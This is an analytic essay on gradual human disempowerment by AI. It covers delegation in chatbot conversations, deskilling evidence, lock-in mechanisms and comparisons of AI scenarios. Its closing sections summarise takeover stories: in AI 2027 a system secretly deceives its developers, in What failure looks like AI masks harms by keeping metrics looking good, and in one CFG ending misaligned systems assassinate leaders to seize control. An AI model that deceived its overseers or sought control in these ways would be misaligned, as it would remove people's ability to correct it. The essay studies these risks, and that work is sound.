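Interviews can show that a job has changed from doing the work to checking the AI's work, but not how often the employee overrules the AI. The term "human in the loop" covers both an employee who rewrites one draft in five and one who accepts every draft.

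### When people ask AI how to live

Personal decisions may be especially easy to hand over, because no colleague reviews, for example, the messages people send to their partners. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

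They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A person can be disempowered in this sense without losing any influence over society. Taking advice isn't disempowering in itself, since a patient who follows a good doctor's orders may be doing exactly what she wants.

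Transcripts rarely reveal what someone truly values. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked mainly for conversations with the potential to disempower, of three types:

- Reality distortion, where the AI may give the user false beliefs or confirm those she has.
- Value judgement distortion, where the user asks the AI to decide what is right or wrong.
- Action distortion, where the user lets the AI make or carry out decisions that depend on her values.

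One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had harmful aims. A stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For action distortion, asking "should I send this now?" was mild, regularly handing over some significant decisions was moderate, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life was severe. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a rather forgiving test on a four-level scale.

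Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Only the last two rows are about delegation, since a person can believe something false without handing over a decision. A small minority of conversations seem to involve giving AI some important personal decisions, and very few seem to involve letting it run much of a person's life. Small rates can still affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

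Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. Rates were also higher when the user was in distress, emotionally attached to the AI, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority.

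In the most striking cases of action distortion, users asked Claude for one romantic message after another and seemed to send them word for word. Claude also supplied the emojis and told users how many hours to wait before replying. Some users later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". About 1 in 5,600 conversations showed signs that someone had acted against their own values in this way, and about 1 in 2,100 showed signs that someone had adopted a false belief. The true numbers are probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

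Users mostly asked for this help, rarely pushed back, and gave up decisions without needing pressure from Claude. This fits the account in which AI gains power through market competition better than one in which it gains power by manipulating people.

### A rising trend and high ratings

Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

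The rates also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain the rise. New Claude models came out at about the time of the increase. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have begun to leave ratings. Complaints about basic mistakes may have become rarer as models made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. The trend is therefore weak evidence that people in general are delegating more.

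Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's words against their own values, but were still above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. A company that trains its AI to please users in the moment could therefore unintentionally encourage people to hand over more of their judgement.

Sharma and colleagues tested part of this risk with a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which replies people will favour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as the average reply. In the experiment, this kind of training neither made the problem much worse nor corrected it.

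The study covers one company's chatbot and analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't track a person over months. It also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether people hand over more decisions because of the chatbot. Someone who asks Claude what to text a date might otherwise have sent whatever her sister suggested.

### How individual cases could change a society

Sharma and colleagues connect these conversations to gradual disempowerment through competition between people. They expect workers to compete with coworkers who use AI before they compete with fully independent AI. If the coworkers who use AI work faster but produce results that reflect human values less well, they could still win, and important work would drift away from what people want.

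Suppose reporters at one local newspaper use AI and each write ten articles a week, while reporters at a rival paper work without it and each write three. The first paper is cheaper to run and buys the second. If its reporters accept the AI's drafts without much thought, the AI's choices about what to emphasize shape most of the local news, even though every article carries a person's name.

This requires the AI's influence to push consistently in one direction. If one draft made a story slightly too harsh on the mayor and the next slightly too kind, the errors would largely cancel out. But millions of people use the same few models, so the models' biases could easily push many drafts the same way. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model changed the opinions people expressed.

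Individual choices also build on one another. A person who lets AI choose her job, and then her city, may end up with colleagues and friends she would not have picked. But gradual disempowerment could also happen without any of this. An official who has been dismissed may still have clear judgment but no decisions left to make.

### Agents that can spend money

Consumer agents let households take the later steps of delegation too. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, run continuously on their own computers and work through the apps their users connect. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give them goals and set rules for what they may do on their own, and there is a separate check before the agents act.

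Payment has stricter rules. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a service that lets the agents pay without seeing the user's card details. It began in November 2026 with US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and confirms each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026).

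The same agent can thus do some things on its own, within the user's rules, but need approval to buy a pair of shoes. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchases over time. It has a good commercial reason to want this, since an agent that needs its user's fingerprint can't buy a cheap flight while the user is asleep. But some retailers and service providers have banned AI agents from their platforms.

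CBS News reports that Meta and Google have also released new assistants, Muse and Gemini. About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so delegation could spread quickly if OpenAI offered all of them an agent that can pay for things. But the number of users wouldn't measure how much they delegated, since some might only ask their agent for recipes.

An AI that can only give advice may still shape what people do. A trial by Luettgau and colleagues, which Sharma and colleagues cite, found that people readily follow personal advice from AI, but that following it didn't improve their well-being.

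### Testing whether people still decide

A bank could test whether its loan officers still exercise judgement by planting a few clearly wrong AI recommendations among the real ones, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Counting how often officers overrule the AI would be less informative, because if they change only 1% of recommendations, the AI may be excellent or the officers may have stopped reading. The bank could use planted errors to distinguish between these explanations, and repeat the test every year to see whether the officers' attention or skill was fading.

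None of the studies of workplace AI described here includes such a test for lending, hiring or public benefits, where a bad decision can harm someone who never chose to use AI. Major corporate decisions are harder to test, because a board can't safely experiment with a false recommendation to buy a rival. According to EconoTimes, Kulveit and colleagues want to track AI's role in such decisions but don't say what level of AI involvement should prompt action. Boards could at least record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. If the final decision almost always matched that recommendation, even where the directors had first disagreed, the AI would be either persuading them or in effect making the decisions itself.

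## What could make the change irreversible?

A board that approves everything its AI recommends could start deciding for itself again next month, but it is much less clear that a whole society could do so after twenty years of deferring to AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of influence they fear as "effectively irreversible", and much of their case for calling it a catastrophe depends on its being irreversible.

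### What counts as permanent

Under Sienicki and Sienicki's strict definition, permanent disempowerment requires the lasting loss of both influence and any realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI does not meet this definition by itself. For example, a city depends completely on its water supply, but its council can still replace the company that runs it.

How much influence people have now also doesn't determine how likely they are to lose it permanently. People in occupied France in 1942 had very little say in how they were governed, but they regained it within a few years. Voters in a prosperous democracy might be in more danger of permanent loss than the French were, even while still in charge, if the last officials who could run the country without AI were about to retire.

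Waiting can't prove that a loss of influence is permanent, because a country that has not recovered its influence by 2060 might still do so later. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask anyone who claims permanence to explain why every realistic way of recovering it would stay blocked.

Whether AI's dominance is irreversible should be judged against the influence people have today, which is limited. A majority of citizens can't have a particular data centre switched off just because they want to, since the law protects its owner. But a large and determined majority can usually get the law changed. AI's dominance would be irreversible if such a majority could no longer do that.

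Few of the mechanisms below clearly meet this test on their own. They can still do great harm, because a loss that takes forty years to undo will last for the rest of many people's lives.

### Lost skills

People who stop doing a task get worse at it, and eventually they retire. If nobody learns the task in the meantime, the skill disappears even though no one decided to give it up.

Suppose a firm has 100 trained buyers. Each year 15% of the remaining buyers leave or lose the skill, and the firm replaces none of them. It has 85 trained buyers after one year, 72 after two, 44 after five (100 × 0.85⁵) and about four after 20.

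Recovery takes longer the later it starts, because fewer experts remain to train newcomers. If each expert can train one newcomer every two years, and nobody leaves in the meantime, a firm with 44 experts has more than 100 again within four years, while a firm with four needs ten years. A firm with none has to learn from written records, from other firms or by trial and error. It might also learn from the AI, as many chess players now learn from programs that can beat them.

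The best-known evidence on AI and lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which the doctor, an endoscopist, examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the tool was on, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the doctors had got used to the tool.

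In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the drop.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest drops, perhaps partly because their earlier rates were high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind,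 hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also said that factors other than AI might have influenced the result.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

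| Share of patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. Their rate was also higher afterwards than before, but that gain almost disappears after adjusting for which doctor did each examination, because doctors who had found more polyps from the start did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase. Neither group had clearly lost or gained skill by the end. However, some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and the trial could have missed a small change.

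The evidence for deskilling in medicine is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another set of colonoscopy data, calls the results a "reassuring signal".

Even if the Polish result is right, it provides little evidence about whether the effect is permanent. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less focused and less motivated without it. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, so a drop within three months looks more like lapsed attention than forgotten knowledge. Their attention might return quickly if the AI were removed, but the study did not test this because the centres kept using the AI on other days.

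The larger risk is that a generation always trains with AI, never learns to do the task without it, and so has no earlier skill to recover. Neither study covers this case. Even the less experienced doctors in Norway had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

### Systems and contracts built around AI

A manufacturer that still employs skilled buyers could find it hard to stop using its AI purchasing agent. Its suppliers may accept orders only in a format that agents use. It may have signed a ten-year contract with a penalty for leaving, and its records may be stored in the software company's system. Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, attributes such lock-in to money already spent, established routines and the need to stay compatible with others. These can keep a technology in use even when a better one is available.

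Railway gauge, the distance between the two rails, is a classic example. Trains built for one gauge can't run on another, so each new line has a reason to copy its neighbours, whatever gauge they use. Puffert (2000) finds in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890* that this copying had divided North America into nine regions by the 1860s, each with a common gauge. According to Puffert's *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History*, gauge differences left by early choices remain an expensive burden on trade within India and Australia and at some national borders.

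But railways have also replaced an entrenched gauge, sometimes very quickly. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 favoured what became the standard gauge, yet the Great Western Railway kept its broader track for decades. Akerlof's *Railway 200* describes thousands of workers converting the last 170 miles or so over one weekend in May 1892. In the American South, railways converted 13,000 miles of track in 1886.

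The Southern railways managed this partly because they belonged to a cartel, a group of companies that set prices together. According to a research summary from the Cato Institute, the cartel let them coordinate the change and recover its cost. A railway that converted alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours. Companies that wanted to reduce their use of AI together might need a similar arrangement, which competition law could forbid unless a government organised it.

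These conversions were easier than giving up AI would be in one respect, because the railways gained traffic by switching from a minority standard to the majority one. A company that went back to human buyers would be leaving the majority and would probably have higher costs every year. It would be more like a country rebuilding its network to a gauge none of its neighbours use, because it values something other than trade.

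Governments and companies can preserve their ability to stop using an AI system by keeping a second supplier or a manual procedure. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that such backups help only if they still work in the conditions that made the main system fail. If a hospital's two AI suppliers rent the same model from the same data centre, a single failure could disable both.

Early technical choices could also make the change harder to reverse. A company with its own copy of an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the numbers that make it up) can keep running it if the developer raises its prices or changes its rules, but a company that uses a closed model over the internet can't. Jedlička expects such choices to have lasting effects, because developers may reuse the data and rules from one generation of models in the next.

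### Lost bargaining power

If AI takes away people's power to strike, withhold taxes or refuse to fight, it also takes away their best means of reversing the other losses. A public that still has that power can force a government to retrain doctors or break a bad contract. Otherwise it has to rely on persuasion, existing law and the goodwill of those in charge.

Besides refusing orders, soldiers and police can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this risk prevents a government from badly mistreating the groups its forces come from. Automated forces would remove this restraint too. To restore it, a government would have to put people back into positions where they could disobey it, and the governments that most need restraining would be the least willing to do so.

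This mechanism comes closest to meeting the strict test, because the people who could reverse the loss would benefit from it. But the evidence is indirect, because no country has yet replaced its army and police with machines, and even states that live on oil money still need soldiers.

Retired people show that a group can do well without the leverage of being needed as workers or soldiers. In rich democracies, they vote and receive a large share of public spending. Part of the reason may be that working voters have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. If almost nobody worked, those younger voters would have no more leverage than retired people do.

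A union that expects software to replace its members in ten years can bargain now for benefits that don't depend on their work, such as company shares or seats on the board. It will have much less bargaining power once the software is ready.

### The political influence of AI owners

Companies that profit from AI have good reason to oppose rules that would limit its use, and as they grow, they have more money to do so. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to the tobacco industry, which spent decades shaping government policy and public attitudes.

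The tobacco industry eventually lost many of those battles, as governments restricted its advertising and banned smoking in many public places. So a rich industry can delay reform for a generation without making it impossible. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly in the 2026 midterms, which suggests that money does not yet decide AI policy.

Unlike tobacco companies, AI companies may supply the systems that write the laws regulating them and choose which news voters read. People trying to show that AI was harming them might also have to rely on AI for the analysis, whereas doctors with no connection to the tobacco industry could count deaths from lung cancer. To reverse the change, a government could limit political spending, break up the largest companies, or pay for independent experts and models, but it would need to act while it could still do without the companies' help.

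Governments could also gain too much influence. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every household an income. Households would then depend on the government instead of employers, and it could threaten to cut off anyone who protests. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because solving the economic problem makes people more vulnerable if the state stops serving them.

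### Short-sighted policy

Even a government that keeps its independence might neglect the problem because something else is always more urgent. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes how this neglect could become permanent. As outrage draws public attention to one crisis after another, governments move money and analysts from prevention to emergencies. After enough crises, nobody is left who can plan for the long term or challenge the AI's recommendations, and rebuilding that staff would take money from the next emergency.

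The paper models the ability of institutions to challenge AI, which it calls capacity, with a short formula:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

If a ministry delegates half its decisions and its staff never practise making them, it loses 13% of its remaining capacity each year (4% plus 9%), and half is gone after five years. In the paper's simulation, capacity falls below the point of no return after about 18 years. Public registers for challenging AI decisions and rules that reserve attention for the most important problems delay this only until about year 25.

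These dates are not evidence about real governments. The formula has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise, and the decline follows from that assumption. The rates are also very uncertain. One of the sources cited for the 9% is a psychology paper, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is a weak basis for estimating how fast a ministry loses expertise.

Governments sometimes invest in long-term prevention after a disaster draws public attention. A flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, and the country spent the next few decades building the Delta Works, a huge system of dams and barriers. Gradual disempowerment is harder to deal with because it might never produce a single event as obvious as a flood.

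### Why AI could make institutions last longer

Past regimes have ended because their rulers died, successors wanted something different, officials lost faith, or rivals defeated them. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do everything people can do could remove most of these causes.

AI could help make the change irreversible by preserving an institution's goals. A country can keep the text of its constitution for centuries, but each generation of judges reads it differently. An AI system that understood the founders' intentions could be stored exactly, since computers can detect and correct copying errors. Centuries later, the institution could start up the original system and ask it how to handle a new case.

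The institution would also need staff who pursued those goals. Human officials age, change their minds and form factions. Copies of an AI official could run in many places, so a fire or a war in one region would not destroy them all. The copies could also check one another and replace any that had come to differ from the original.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They don't predict that anyone will do this. Their argument also depends on AI that reliably keeps its goals. Today's models don't, so an institution that relied on them might preserve a mistake or collapse.

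This kind of lock-in could preserve a bill of rights or a dictatorship. Even well-intended lock-in could cause trouble, because people's moral views change. *Policy myopia* gives the example of public systems in 2050 that still follow the values of 2026, though citizens may by then care about things that nobody thought to include.

A purely market-driven scenario has no founders and no fixed goals, and its leading companies may keep replacing one another, but people might still be unable to reverse the change. Horses did not regain their place in transport when one carmaker overtook another. Competition still leaves the outcome more open than control by a single institution that can stop all challengers, so the change would be most likely to become permanent if a period of competition ended with one group in control.

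### Measuring human influence and limiting AI's role

Most proposals for keeping the change reversible begin with measurement, since people are unlikely to resist a loss they haven't noticed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. They also suggest tracking the complexity of laws, as a rough sign of whether citizens can understand them.

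These measures show how much people rely on AI, but not whether they could go back to working without it. To test that, a hospital or tax office could switch off its AI for a day each year and record what its staff can still do. If the tax office processed 60% of its usual cases one year and 35% the next, its staff would be getting worse at working without AI. Competition discourages such tests because companies would lose a day's output and wouldn't want customers or investors to see a bad result. Regulators would probably have to require the tests of all firms in an industry.

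Governments could also limit what AI may decide, for example by requiring human approval for critical decisions or restricting AI systems from owning assets and trading in markets. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more such a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. The easiest way to evade it is to have a person approve everything the AI decides. *Policy myopia* adds that a formal right to challenge AI decisions might make things worse if challenges almost never succeed, because the procedure would make the decisions look legitimate.

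Limits on AI are therefore most likely to work where they reduce economic output only slightly and a regulator can check compliance. For example, a rule that only people may order the police to use force would reduce output little and cover relatively few decisions. Companies would lose a lot of output if people had to approve every purchase, and they would soon turn the approval into a formality. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to work mostly as stopgaps.

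### Keeping people able to take over

Organisations could pay some people to keep practising work that AI normally does. The Norwegian figures give a rough idea of how this would affect patients. Suppose less experienced endoscopists did one examination in five without AI. Going by the unadjusted rates, AI helped them find a polyp in 7.6 more patients per 100, so the practice would mean finding one in about 1.5 fewer patients per 100 overall, and those patients would be worse off. AI didn't measurably help the experienced doctors, so the trial gives no sign that their patients would lose out.

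Competition puts the most pressure on training. A firm that trains people to do its purchasing bears the expense, while a rival can hire them away in an emergency or do without them and charge less. Each firm would therefore rather have another firm preserve the skill. Countries handle a similar problem in defence by funding military reserves through taxes, and they could fund reserves of doctors, engineers and officials the same way.

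*Policy myopia* proposes giving institutions that work on prevention constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change. It would also reserve some major decisions for human deliberation, even when AI would decide better, because people who never deliberate forget how. It acknowledges that both measures would waste money. In its simulation, protected budgets alone delay the point of no return to about year 38, though this result has the same weaknesses as the simulation's other results. Real protected budgets would be under most pressure during a war or a recession, when rival countries were spending everything on immediate needs.

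### Spreading ownership

Spreading ownership, as Davidson suggests, would make people less dependent on the state. A government can stop a yearly payment in one budget, but it would have to seize property to take away shares that people hold in their own names, and courts and voters are more likely to notice that.

People who live on the income from their shares fall behind owners who reinvest everything. Suppose a public fund earns 10% a year and pays out 4%, while the rest of the economy's wealth grows at 10%. The fund still grows by 6% a year, so its payments keep rising and could protect people's income for a very long time. But its share of total wealth halves in about 19 years, and people lose influence over companies as the fund's share of shareholder votes shrinks.

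Countries also compete for AI companies. If a country taxes them heavily to pay for such a fund, they may build their next data centres elsewhere. A government could lose less of this investment by taking its stake early, while companies still need its land, electricity and permits.

### International agreement

Each of these measures has drawbacks, so a country that adopts them when others don't may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could then be the ones whose people have the least influence. An international agreement would remove much of this pressure if countries could verify that others were keeping to it. They could verify rules about large data centres fairly easily, because the centres are hard to hide, but it would be very hard to check that ministers were making their own decisions rather than leaving them to AI.

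The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that countries can agree to abandon an entrenched technology. It led them to give up nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. It also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that didn't join, which gave them a reason to join. But industry found substitutes that did the same job at a tolerable cost, and giving up CFCs didn't put a country's army at a disadvantage. AI would be harder to abandon, because people are a much more expensive substitute for it and an army that gave it up could be weaker than rivals that kept it.

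An agreement strong enough to stop every country from cheating could become a danger. It might need a powerful international body with advanced AI of its own, similar to the institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. Governments could limit the risk by having the agreement expire every ten years unless they renewed it. People would then have a regular chance to change their minds, but any government that wanted to race ahead could prepare for the expiry date.

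## How scenarios are built and compared

Researchers write scenarios because nobody can run an experiment in which a country leaves its decisions to AI for 20 years and then tries to take them back. Some researchers tell a single story with dates. Others take two uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, and describe the four futures that result. Others combine many variables and keep the combinations that make sense.

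### A single story with dates

The best-known single scenario is *AI 2027*, which a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research, and within about a year its systems go from matching the best programmers to being superintelligent. In autumn 2027 the company finds evidence that its leading system has been deceiving it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company carries on to stay ahead of China, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and builds obedient AI, which leaves a small committee with enormous power.

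Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025) covers a longer period and focuses more on ordinary business. In its scenario, AI first changes software companies, then ends most white-collar work, and robots take over much physical production during the 2030s.

A writer who uses dates has to decide what happens in which order. A general claim that companies will come to depend on AI doesn't require this. But if a manufacturer dismisses its last trained buyer in March 2031, the writer also has to decide whether a law requiring human review passed before then, and who was left to do the reviewing. Dates also make a scenario easy to check against later events.

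The drawback is that readers can't tell which of the many assumptions produced the ending. *AI 2027* partly avoids this problem because its two endings share a history until autumn 2027, so the difference between them comes mostly from one decision.

### Four futures from two uncertainties

O'Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future* explains a method that many companies use. A planner chooses two important uncertainties and draws them as crossing lines, which gives four quadrants. Each quadrant represents a different future, and the planner looks for actions that make sense in all four.

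The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) builds its scenarios by combining how far AI advances by 2030 with how well workers' skills develop. It therefore separates rapid progress with a prepared workforce from rapid progress with an unprepared one. Snyder's *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (2026), written for business leaders at the Wharton School, also describes four futures.

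The same method works for two of the questions that divide the main views on market-driven change:

| | People keep the decisions | People hand decisions to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Human work keeps its value** | Staff use AI as a tool and set its aims | Well-paid staff approve whatever AI proposes |
| **Human work loses its value** | People live on capital or transfers but still govern | People have neither bargaining power nor control |

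This table is easy to remember and discuss, but it leaves out whether people could reverse the change. Adding that question would double the number of futures to eight, which is too many for a workshop to explore in much depth.

Actions that suit every quadrant can also be too vague to help. One of the World Economic Forum's "no-regret" strategies is "Start small, build fast, scale what works", which is so general that it would apply in almost any year. A better example is the yearly test in which a tax office works without its AI, because it costs little if people keep control and would be very useful if they were losing it.

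### Combining many variables

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a more systematic method for *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios it finished in April 2025. CFG listed 25 factors that could affect important decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI could make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster.

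Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The team removed those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, CFG ruled out the 128 sets that combine an escalating AI race between the United States and China with no automated AI research. The team grouped the remaining sets into about ten stories, which 20 outside experts helped revise.

The result can look more objective than it is. CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because it considered those futures unlikely. The number of its stories that contain a disaster therefore doesn't indicate how probable a disaster is, and CFG deliberately gave no probabilities.

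The choice of questions matters even more for market-driven scenarios. CFG treated job losses and rapid uptake as consequences of other factors, and public backlash as a cause of those factors, so it made none of the three a question among its nine. Its method therefore couldn't separately vary how fast firms adopt AI that already works or whether the public stops them, which are the points on which Narayanan, Kapoor and Jedlička disagree most with Kulveit and colleagues.

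*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), scores each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on AI's adoption, as well as on its capability, who has access to it, its security, the displacement of workers and cooperation between countries. An earlier version treated displacement as part of adoption. GO-Science separated them because how widely people use AI is a separate question from how it affects their jobs.

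That earlier version, which GO-Science made in 2023, shows how much the final choice depends on judgement. Two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties gave 32 combinations. The team eliminated the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

In two of the 2026 scenarios, AI systems are generally safe and about equally capable. By 2030 they can do most of what a remote worker does. In "Augmented Growth", law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and many new jobs appear. In "Transformation Economy", companies remove people from most tasks, many office workers lose their jobs, and most of the profits leave the UK. Comparing the two shows that technical safety and capability don't determine how much people lose.

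The main sets differ in what they let vary:

| Set | What varies | What stays fixed or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| CFG | Mainly whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates | Slow adoption of very capable AI as a separate possibility |
| GO-Science | Six uncertainties, scored from 1 to 5 | New action by the UK government |
| World Economic Forum | AI's progress and workers' skills | Who makes the decisions |
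| Laine | Nothing, since it is one history | Every other path |

GO-Science left new UK policies out of its scenarios so that officials could test their own ideas against each one. This suits its purpose, but it means the scenarios can't show whether a government would resist in time. GO-Science also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though it acknowledges that one could increase without the other. As a result, none of its five scenarios combines very capable AI with slow adoption, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor now expect.

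Scenario sets also go out of date quickly. GO-Science's earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* warned that parts of it might soon be outdated. In "Slow Burn", the most cautious of the 2026 scenarios, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. Narayanan says many companies had already reached that point three months after the scenarios came out.

### Comparing stories by different authors

In 2021 Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin proposed a scheme for comparing stories of AI takeover. They asked how fast AI's abilities grow, whether one system or many end up in control, and how the systems' goals differ from what people want. They also considered how strongly competition pushes people to keep using dangerous AI, and when the outcome becomes irreversible. Their scheme can also accommodate two later stories, gradual disempowerment and *AI 2027*:

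| | *What failure looks like*, part one | Production web | Gradual disempowerment | *AI 2027*, race ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | No sudden jump | No sudden jump in the main version | No sudden jump needed | About a year from expert programmer to superintelligence |
| **AI systems** | Many | Many, in a network of companies | Many | A few, with one far ahead |
| **Alignment** | Pursue measurable targets that roughly match what people want | Pursue output and profit | May do exactly what their owners want | The leading system secretly pursues its own goals |
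| **Competitive pressure** | Strong | Very strong | Strong in business and politics | A race between companies and between countries |
| **Point of irreversibility** | No clear moment | When people depend on the companies and can't shut them down | No clear moment, but after institutions stop needing people | After leaders keep using the system and give it more power |

The features of a scenario depend on one another. If AI becomes superintelligent within weeks, people have no time to react, so the scenario needs little competitive pressure. A slow scenario needs a reason why companies and governments keep using harmful AI for years.

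A scenario in which the harm is easy to see needs a stronger explanation of why people don't intervene. In *What failure looks like*, AI systems keep crime figures and living standards looking good, so fewer people object. Companies in the production web pursue only output, so their accidents would be more visible. Clarke and Martin conclude that competition must be stronger in the production web to stop people from intervening. They also expect that scenario to become irreversible sooner, because the companies can take over without first learning to make conditions look good.

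Gradual disempowerment fits the scheme less well because Clarke and Martin define a takeover as AI systems with undesirable goals making the most important decisions, and the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require such goals. Comparing market-driven scenarios also requires asking whether the companies and governments that own the AI still have reason to serve people.

### Whether a fast path would overtake a gradual one

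*AI 2027* raises an objection to every gradual scenario. CFG expects that AI able to do AI research could compress years of progress into months. If people were on course to lose their influence slowly until 2045, but automated research produced superintelligence in 2030, a takeover, or a small group using AI to seize power, could decide the outcome 15 years before the gradual process finished. If this is likely, people working to prevent gradual disempowerment may be preparing for a scenario that won't happen.

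Mowshowitz replies that the danger would continue even if people survived the fast part. In what he calls Phase 1, people have to prevent catastrophic misuse of AI and make it do what its users and developers want. In Phase 2, people have to keep effective control of the future even though AI is better than they are at almost everything. He considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome for a world that gets through Phase 1, because anyone who keeps people in charge loses to rivals who don't.

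In CFG's "Take-off" scenario, AI runs entire organisations by 2030, and the people nominally in charge approve its recommendations. In one ending, misaligned systems assassinate dozens of leaders with small drones and take control. In the other, most countries pay everyone a basic income and people are healthier than ever, but many withdraw from public life because they can no longer understand or influence what happens. AI systems still consult them but no longer act only in their interest.

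In this scenario, rapid progress makes the gradual process happen sooner. That is plausible if many companies and countries have powerful AI and continue to compete. Phase 2 would look very different if one developer or government were so far ahead that it had no serious rivals. It could then keep people in charge without falling behind, and the main danger would be how it used its power. The slower ending of *AI 2027* is closer to this case, since a small committee controls the leading AI.

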